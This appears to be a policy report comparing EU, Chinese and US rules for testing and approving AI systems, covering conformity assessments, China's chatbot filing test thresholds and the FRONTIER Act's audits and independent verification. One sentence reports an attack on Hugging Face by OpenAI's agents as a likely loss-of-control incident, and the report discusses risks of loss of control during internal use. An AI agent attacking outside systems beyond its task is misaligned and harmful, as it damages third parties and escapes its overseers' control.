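The Act's rules for high-risk systems address problems that a test for weapons capabilities would not reveal, such as a hiring tool that marks down older applicants. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency.

The Act classifies some AI systems as high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which include hiring, dismissal, credit scoring, exam supervision and emergency dispatch. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do.

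Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system, which sets out in writing how it develops and monitors its products and who is responsible for each task.

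The legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for every purpose in Annex III except biometrics, which means the provider does the assessment without an outside body. A provider of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can do the same if it has applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to do assessments. Makers of medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure they already know, with the AI requirements added.

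A provider may have to pay for the assessment more than once. VDE, a German engineering association, notes that a provider must repeat it after a substantial modification unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

Legally trained readers can disagree about whether a system complies with the Act. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, many with deliberate breaches. Three people with legal training then scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the Act. Their agreement was only moderate. For one credit-scoring system, one reader gave the lowest score and the other two gave the highest. A company that assesses itself could therefore reach the wrong answer in good faith, and a cautious one will pay for a second opinion.

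Software might reduce that expense. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the human median on all but seven excerpts. But OpenAI's o3 mini rated more than half of them more compliant than the human readers did, and a company that trusted it would have missed breaches. The excerpts were short and invented, while a real assessment may include source code and interviews with staff.

### The delay to December 2027

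Providers of high-risk systems were due to start complying on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the deadlines. Systems in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* traces the delay to a package of simplifications that the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

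The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late preparation by public bodies. The technical standards were not ready, and many national authorities and assessment arrangements were not in place. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would have significantly raised the cost of compliance. This argument is reasonable, since a provider without standards must pay someone to guess what the law requires and may have to redo the work once the standards appear.

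The delay leaves job applicants, borrowers and others whom these systems judge without the protection of the requirements, and this could last well beyond 2027. A provider that puts a system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and leave old designs unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must meet the requirements by August 2030 at the latest.

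Lawmakers did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, so the delay saves a frontier developer nothing on its capability tests.

### Where the cost estimates come from

Articles about the Act often repeat three figures: €7,500 per assessment, up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% of a project's cost. Marino and colleagues take the €7,500 from Haataja and Bryson (2021) and the 17% from Laurer and colleagues (2021). *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) takes the €400,000 from Koh and colleagues (2024) and says it applies to some types of AI system.

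In 2021, the Commission published its first draft of the Act with an impact assessment. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the Brussels think tank where Laurer and colleagues worked, led the supporting study.

The €7,500 is the top of the Commission's range for verifying one high-risk system, and it excludes the cost of making the system compliant. The range starts at €3,000. Marino and colleagues also quote a Commission estimate that an assessment takes up to two and a half days. At €3,000 a day, that comes to €7,500, so the two figures are probably the same estimate in different units.

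The CEPS study based the 17% on an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It estimated that the staff time needed to meet the requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness would cost about €29,000. This assumes that the company would otherwise have done none of that work. Laurer and colleagues stressed that the figure was therefore a maximum, and that it applied only to high-risk systems.

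Later authors have conflated the two. Marino and colleagues write that an assessment can cost €7,500 and account for up to 17% of a project's total expense. Both figures could be true only of a project costing about €44,000.

The €400,000 appears to be mostly the cost of a quality management system. CEPS estimated that a company without one would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The highest set-up estimate plus one year of maintenance comes to roughly €400,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, publicised that total in 2021 as the possible cost to a small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system. Calling it a cost "per system" is misleading because it is a fixed cost, and one quality system can serve many products. A manufacturer that already runs such a system for medical devices would need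 to add much less.

None of these numbers measures the cost of testing a frontier model, because lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models after the 2021 draft, during the negotiations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) nevertheless applies the €400,000 and the 17% to "systems and models" together. For a model that cost €300 million to develop, 17% would be €51 million, which seems too high. Testing costs depend on which dangers the testers examine and how thoroughly, and there is no reason for them to rise in proportion to training costs. The €7,500 is too low, as it would barely pay for a few days of a specialist's time.

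The estimates do matter to a frontier company that sells its own high-risk product. If it offers a hiring tool built on its own model, it has to test the model for systemic risks and also assess the tool. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office supervises most systems of this kind. The office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from a company that breaks the rules.

### Relief for small firms and for people who modify models

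Small providers of high-risk systems get several concessions, and the 2026 amendment extended many of them to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies can simplify parts of their quality management further, an option the Act originally reserved for the smallest businesses.

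Fines are also lower for small mid-caps. Where the Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, the lower figure applies to them, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €3 million. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, where companies can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

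These measures reduce paperwork more than engineering work. A five-person company still has to show that its hiring tool is accurate and that a human can oversee it.

The Act's main concession for general-purpose models goes to providers that publish a model's weights under a free licence and don't charge for the model. They can skip the technical documentation and the information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Above the systemic-risk threshold, providers of open and closed models have the same duties. The Act also exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

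Someone who fine-tunes another company's model usually takes on no provider duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations, far beyond the means of any ordinary start-up. Even then, the modifier has to document only its own changes and new training data. Unlike the fixed fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047, this one rises with the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

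A firm can turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one with very little computing power. A small firm that adapts a general writing assistant to rank job applicants, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must assess it. The original provider must help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing, and since the 2026 amendment it can face a fine if it doesn't. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A large supplier can therefore avoid the cost of helping by adding a sentence to its terms of use, and the small firm would then have to find another supplier or do without the information it needs.

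## China's security assessment before public release

In practice, China requires a company to get official approval before it offers a chatbot to the public, which neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act does. The company has to test the model, send the results to the regulator, let officials try the model and wait until they are satisfied. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, and it has operated in China since 2023. But the tests mainly check for answers that Chinese law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state, and barely cover the catastrophic risks listed in the American laws.

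### Who has to file

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model).

The measures require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase is vague, but Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, found that it generally covers every generative AI product open to the public, and perhaps some meant only for businesses. Because the measures set no threshold for computing power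 or revenue, a five-person company with a small chatbot has the same basic duty as Alibaba.

The measures don't explicitly require a provider to wait for approval. Their filing duty comes from an older registry for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. Companies file there within ten working days of starting a service. Scholars disagree about whether companies need approval in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that lawyers see many companies merely registering their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), gets access to models before launch and can block them. The same lawyers described the procedure as poorly formalised and constantly changing,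 so details from 2024 may be out of date.

The penalties look mild next to the EU's. Under the measures, officials apply the penalties in existing data and cybersecurity laws. Where those laws set none, officials can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Losing market access probably matters more. According to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT on 31 July 2023 because they lacked the permits required in China. The store was applying an earlier rule on synthetic media, and the new measures took effect two weeks later.

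### From self-assessment to national review

Guangzhou's guide for applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the process in six steps. A company first contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form. It then gathers its documents, runs its own tests on the model and writes up the results. The fourth step is to submit everything, including the assessment report, the list of blocked keywords, the test questions and the rules for staff who label training data.

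The company also supplies test accounts, some with its extra content filters on and some with them off, so officials can see how the model behaves by itself as well as what a customer would see.

In the fifth step, the provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it or corrects the paperwork and applies again. If it passes, the province sends the file to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time. A model that passes this review gets a filing number, which the company displays on its product. If the model fails this review, the company has to file again.

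One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail the assessment, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may spend a long time revising and resubmitting, especially when they don't know what to fix. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, describes a company whose model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some guesswork.

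### The test in numbers

The current test comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is recommended rather than mandatory, but it is meant to support filing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it takes a risk.

The standard lists 31 safety risks. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, in every language and type of content that its service offers. It writes at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning discrimination and political or otherwise prohibited content, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Testers then put a random sample of the questions to the service and check how many answers are free of all 31 risks.

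Two further question banks test refusals, one with questions the model must refuse and the other with questions it must answer. The second covers sensitive but legitimate subjects, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Without this bank, a company could make a model look safe by having it refuse anything remotely political.

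| Check | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Safe answers, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

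Suppose a start-up tests a new chatbot. Reviewers find a listed risk in 70 of 1,000 answers, so 93% are clean, and the software check finds 92% clean. Both results pass. The chatbot also refuses 291 of the 300 forbidden questions (97%), which passes, but it fails because it refuses 24 of the 300 legitimate ones (8%). The company retrains it to be less cautious. It then refuses only 12 legitimate questions (4%), but its refusals of forbidden ones fall to 282 (94%), three short of the minimum. The company has to retrain it again to better distinguish the two kinds of question.

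A company also needs its model to exceed the 90% threshold by some margin, because results vary with the sample. If exactly 90% of a model's answers are safe, a random sample of 1,000 will fall below the threshold almost half the time. If 92% are safe, the model will pass nearly every time.

The 90% requirement applies to what the model produces before any further processing, so a company can't meet it by adding a keyword filter. That figure is in the main text of the standard, but the refusal rates and question bank sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference", which gives officials some room to accept other methods or ask for more.

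The assessment also covers training data. A company must not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. Reviewers then examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

It is hard to know how strictly officials apply these requirements. The CAC doesn't publish what it tests in its own inspections, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the priority. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

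### Which harms the test can find

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age or health. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets, and seven concern people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive services such as medical information.

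None of these specifically covers help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent might count under terrorism or the catch-all for other illegal content, but the test would still record only whether the chatbot gave a forbidden answer. A capability test would measure how much the model could help a novice. The pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, but even one working recipe for a nerve agent would be too many.

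AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* told providers to watch for long-term risks. The 2025 standard that replaced it has no such clause, so the formal test is now narrower on this point.

Newer work may widen the assessment's scope again. In July 2026 China began work on a mandatory national standard for the security of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. *智能体安全新国标立项* (ITBear科技资讯, 2026) says the standard is meant to prevent systemic risks from agents and protect networks and data. These aims come closer to addressing cyberattack and loss of control, but the standard is still being planned and companies do not yet have to pass a test under it. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports that a national working group met the same month to discuss AI safety standards in six areas, including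 rules for particular industries, that were due for public comment.

The government seems to take larger dangers seriously. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Magzter reports that China has added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan prepares officials for an emergency but doesn't give developers a test to run. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) links the Chinese review to information control and state supervision, whereas American pre-release testing focuses on cybersecurity and national security.

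### How many services pass, and how long it takes

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed registration, a lighter procedure for products that directly use a model already on file. At the end of 2024, the totals were 302 and 105, according to Digital Policy Alert.

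These figures leave out failures, which the government doesn't publish. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45% had registered. Bit Wise warns against treating the rest as rejected, because academic institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

The interim measures set no deadline for a decision. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months and a registration roughly two to three, though these are rough figures from a commercial website. If the product is otherwise ready to sell, a three-month wait would cost the small developer in the earlier example, with $5,000 of income at stake each day, about $450,000. A six-month wait would cost about $900,000.

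In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. That August the head of the CAC promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs. The agency completed about 20 filings a month in 2024 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. The increase could be due to more reviewers or easier reviews, and the totals don't show which.

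### What small firms pay

Neither the standard nor the Guangzhou guide gives the cost of a filing, but both describe the work involved. Most of the cost is fixed, because even a very small company needs at least 3,000 test questions and a list of 10,000 blocked keywords, and someone has to judge at least 1,600 answers by hand. The question banks need updating every month and the keywords every week, and the company has to repeat its own assessment after each important update to the model. It must also employ people to monitor the service, although how many can depend on the service's size.

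Officials may expect much more than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a cottage industry of online vendors who promise to get companies through the assessment.

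A small firm can avoid much of the burden by building on someone else's filed model. If its app only sends questions to that model through an API, the firm just needs the lighter registration, which the local CAC office handles. The Guangzhou guide doesn't require a security assessment report for this registration. The app must display the name and number of the model it uses.

The firm loses this option if it changes the model. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, by AppInChina, a company that sells filing services, says that a firm needs a full filing if it fine-tunes a model or runs one independently. This is much stricter than SB 1047 or the EU's AI Act, which apply a model developer's duties only to far larger modifications.

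The rules therefore push small firms towards renting a large company's model unchanged, even when a free model with some extra training would suit their customers better. Registrations rose by 60% between the end of June and the end of October 2026, and filings by 26%. The rules may explain some of that difference, but renting a model is also easier and often cheaper to begin with.

### Research and internal use

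The interim measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A university can train and study a model without filing it, and a bank can use one to help its own staff. Products offered only to customers abroad are also exempt. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, note that the government added this exemption after public comments on its first draft, greatly reducing the burden on companies still developing a model.

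The exemption protects research, but it also means the assessment comes too late to prevent harm that occurs before release. Under China's interim measures, a company could train a model that is very good at breaking into computers and run it internally for months without filing anything. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use.

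## American federal proposals for testing and audits in 2026

No US federal law requires developers to test a frontier model or get approval before releasing it, whereas China requires companies to get official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. During 2026 the federal government asked companies to submit models voluntarily, while members of Congress drafted bills that would require safety plans and outside audits. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, goes further than the state laws because someone outside the company would judge whether its safety plan is good enough. It would also stop states from enforcing their own frontier safety laws.

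### Voluntary tests before release

In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, made testing agreements with developers. These agreements bind only the companies that sign them. CAISI's position is also insecure, because no act of Congress established it. On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

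Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in early June, asks developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The order gives tasks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, which fits the American focus on cyber and national security risks.

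An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The large developer in the first section's example has $1 million of income at stake each day, so a 90-day wait would cost it $90 million and a 30-day wait $30 million. The real cost is probably much lower, since staff can keep working on the product during the review, and a company that finds the delay too expensive can decline.

The order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing. A classified threshold determines which models the review covers. Secrecy may make sense if publishing the threshold would reveal which abilities worry the intelligence agencies, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the review covers the right models.

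### OpenAI's plan for a compulsory test

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders at the time. The blueprint would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI could not block the release, and the requirement would lapse at a deadline.

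A test like this can still be useful. If CAISI found that a model could break into a widely used operating system, the government could warn the operating system's maker and give it time to fix the flaws. The model's developer might also choose to delay the release, knowing that officials had seen the results, but the evaluation alone would not require it to.

The deadline in OpenAI's plan protects developers from a slow agency, whereas in China a company has to wait when the regulator falls behind. But if CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release its model and the public would bear the risk of an unfinished test. The deadline therefore works well only if CAISI has enough people and computing power to meet it.

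### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

In the same week, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft was 269 pages long, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and covered much more than testing. For example, it would have extended a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules.

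The draft's most disputed part was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) gives two examples of California requirements that the draft framework would have overridden. One makes developers of every size publish a summary of their training data. The draft would have put transparency duties on frontier developers instead, and not on start-ups or open-source projects. It would also have substituted voluntary standards for part of a law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video.

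LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. But it concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) dates the introduction to 23 July and lists six sponsors, three from each party. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the details below come from the July text, which is the most complete version of the plan.

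### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers apply to developers that exceed a set revenue and also reach a set level of spending on AI development, which includes training, security and testing. Both amounts cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

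| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | No minimum | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | No minimum | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties added | Report on each new model; incident reports | Published safety framework; reports on internal use; registration | Continuing assessment of whether its precautions are adequate |
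| Outside check | None | Yearly audit | Licensed assessor, reporting at least every six months |

Three hypothetical developers that have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations could fall into different tiers of the bill. A start-up that has spent $700 million on AI in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. A mid-sized company that has spent $6 billion and earned $3 billion would count as large. A technology giant that has spent $60 billion and earned $45 billion would count as very large and have every duty in the bill.

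Because developers must meet both conditions, a very well-funded laboratory can also end up in the lowest tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on models used only for its own research, and had earned nothing, would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. As long as it released nothing, its main duty would be to report incidents. This is a serious gap, because loss of control can happen inside a laboratory before any release.

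SB 53 would classify some developers differently because its threshold for a large developer is $500 million in revenue in the previous year, with no minimum spending. A company that had $600 million in revenue last year but has spent $700 million on AI would be a large developer in California and in the lowest tier federally. SB 53 would not count a company with $2 billion in AI spending and $30 million in annual revenue as large, although it would be large federally.

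The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes cheaper and more companies pass 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds to release some of them from the law. But if better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it. The EU's Act is more adaptable in this respect because the European Commission can add such a model to its list.

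### What each tier adds

The start-up would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release. The report would cover the same basic matters as under SB 53, and any risk assessments the developer carried out under a framework. Since the start-up needs no framework, it could have very little to report on risk. It could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain the redactions and send the Under Secretary the full version.

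All three developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The definition of an incident is much wider than California's, because stolen model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, would probably count as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill doesn't define that phrase, so a company could dispute it.

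The bill also covers cyberattacks in which a person directs the model step by step, which the state laws do not. Its definition of catastrophic risk adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That clause applies whether or not a person oversees the model. The minimum harm is the same as in the state laws.

The mid-sized company would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework would cover similar topics to California's, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it within 180 days of the bill becoming law and review them every year. How much this improves on SB 53, which lets developers choose their own promises, depends on whether those requirements, for example, only call for a section on biological weapons or specify how to test for them.

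The same company would report to the Under Secretary, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It would also register each year and pay a fee, much as in New York.

Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. State attorneys general could join the scheme, receive reports and sue on their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives employees no way to report a violation.

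### Audits and independent verification

A large developer would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, which checks whether the company has followed its own framework. For very large developers, the bill adds a review by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, which would judge whether the framework and the company's precautions more generally are adequate. Suppose the technology giant's framework promises to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, but only by giving it a multiple-choice quiz. The auditor would confirm that the company gave the model the quiz. The IVO could object that a quiz reveals little about whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help, and recommend a better test.

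The IVO would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. If it delivered a critical report on 1 March, the company would have until 15 March to describe what it had done or planned to do about the problems. The IVO would have another week to judge whether that was enough. By 31 March the company would have to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

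If the IVO later found that a favourable assessment no longer held, perhaps because a new training method had made the model more capable, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. These assessments and reports would take up specialists' time throughout the year, but they wouldn't necessarily delay a release, because the bill sets no waiting period and doesn't require the IVO's approval.

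The bill is less clear about a developer that refuses to fix the problems an IVO finds. The developer must describe how it plans to carry out the recommended changes, and the bill penalises false statements about those plans, but it does not directly ban releasing a model without the changes. The Under Secretary's rules could partly fill this gap because they would have to cover when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, the developer would face pressure from publicity, lawsuits over specific violations and, if the danger were imminent, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary.

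The IVO would have strong protection from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without such protection, few organisations would accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the protection also gives an IVO less reason to be careful, so the bill relies on the threat of losing its licence instead. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had recommended adequate fixes and the developer had failed to make them.

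Catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO might keep its licence for years before anyone noticed its mistakes. Extra assessments could reveal some of them sooner. The bill also requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, although each very large developer would hire its own. Developers might prefer an IVO with a reputation for leniency, which could give IVOs a reason to be lenient to attract clients. Congress's audit office would report to it each year on how independent the IVOs were and whether there were enough of them.

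### Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The standard that IVOs would apply is unusual. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large both are. If B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, a model passes when:

B > p × H

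Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $20 billion of benefits and considers one possible catastrophe, a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. The model passes as long as the probability of the pandemic is below 2%. The calculation would therefore allow a 1-in-60 chance of a man-made pandemic, which few people would accept in exchange for those benefits.

The standard also doesn't require cheap improvements once a model has passed. If the probability of the pandemic is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, which is less than the benefits. A $50 million safeguard that cut the probability to 0.1% would prevent $9 billion of expected harm, but the model could pass without it. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would probably have required the safeguard.

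Because each model is judged separately, ten models that each carried an independent 1% risk could all pass, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10%. The comparison also counts all of a model's benefits but only its catastrophic harms, so thousands of unfair loan decisions would not affect the result.

The same standard becomes extremely strict under different assumptions. An assessor who thought a model might cause human extinction could multiply even a tiny probability by billions of lives and fail almost any model. The bill doesn't explain how to value a life, or whether the developer's profits count as benefits. It also doesn't specify whether an IVO should compare a new model with no model or with similar models already on sale. If a rival's model already helps scientists and criminals nearly as much, the new one may add little benefit and little risk.

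There is a good argument for weighing a model's benefits against its risks. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would prevent the release of many useful models, since nobody can prove that a capable model is completely safe. The standard also lets an assessor consider benefits such as medical research or better cyber defence, and it requires more safety from a model with few benefits.

The hardest part is estimating the probability. A capability test can measure whether a model helps novices with part of a weapon, but not how many people will try to build one or how many will succeed. In the pandemic example, one competent assessor might put the risk at 0.5% and another at 5%. The expected harm would then be $5 billion or $50 billion, so the model would pass with the first assessor and fail with the second. Estimating the benefits is difficult too, and people who are good at testing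 for biological risks may know little about economics.

An IVO would probably turn the standard into tests that are easier to measure. To get a licence, it would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part adequate. The plan might require that novices using the model do no better than a control group at key laboratory steps, or that expert attackers fail to get past the safeguards within a fixed number of hours. An IVO could apply such tests fairly consistently, but the pass marks would then determine how much risk the public accepts, and the formula is of little use in choosing them.

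### The dispute over preemption

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still regulate how companies and individuals use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies and apply general laws such as fraud law. For example, a state could normally still prohibit employers from letting a model reject job applicants on its own, provided the law put no duties on the model's developer.

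The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, which would have reached any law specifically regulating model development. But the draft's preemption would have ended after three years, while the Act's has no end date. A developer might prefer either, depending on which state laws it expects. Someone who wants states to be able to respond to new dangers has reason to worry about indefinite preemption, even if it covers fewer subjects.

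The wording could also lead to lawsuits. The bill bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Its sponsors clearly want this to cover laws that states have already passed, but a state could argue that the obligations in those laws aren't new.

The bill also leaves unclear whether states could regulate developers of smaller models. The preemption clause applies to anyone who builds an AI model, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to frontier models. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 operations, as AB 1 proposes, a court might have to decide whether the state could still regulate developers whose models fall between the two thresholds. If the state couldn't, those developers would have no duties under either law.

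The July text also creates a timing problem because it gives large developers a year to publish their first federal frameworks but doesn't delay preemption. If it became law on 1 March 2027, California could no longer enforce SB 53's framework duty from that day, on the sponsors' reading, and the federal duty would start on 1 March 2028. For up to a year, a company could drop a safety promise without breaking either law. Congress could fix this by making preemption start when the federal duties do.

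Supporters of preemption reasonably argue that it would lower developers' costs. A developer would deal with one regulator, one registration and one deadline for reporting incidents, and could use the time it saved for testing. The saving may be modest, though, because the three state laws already share most of their definitions and framework topics. For a very large developer, continuing IVO assessments would probably cost more than preemption saved.

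People who support federal rules also disagree about whether the trade is worthwhile. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the FRONTIER Act better than the earlier draft but wants critical changes, and notes that preemption remains controversial. The consumer group Public Knowledge supports the bill. Its Nicholas Garcia argues for binding rules that apply during a model's development, before its deployment and after it is in wide use, in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

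The federal bill is stronger than SB 53 in several ways, including its incident reports, daily penalties and assessments of whether a plan is adequate. The strongest objection is that Congress might keep the bill's preemption of state law but weaken the rest during negotiations. States would then lose the power to act, and the federal law would do little more than theirs.

### Competing bills and the position in December 2026

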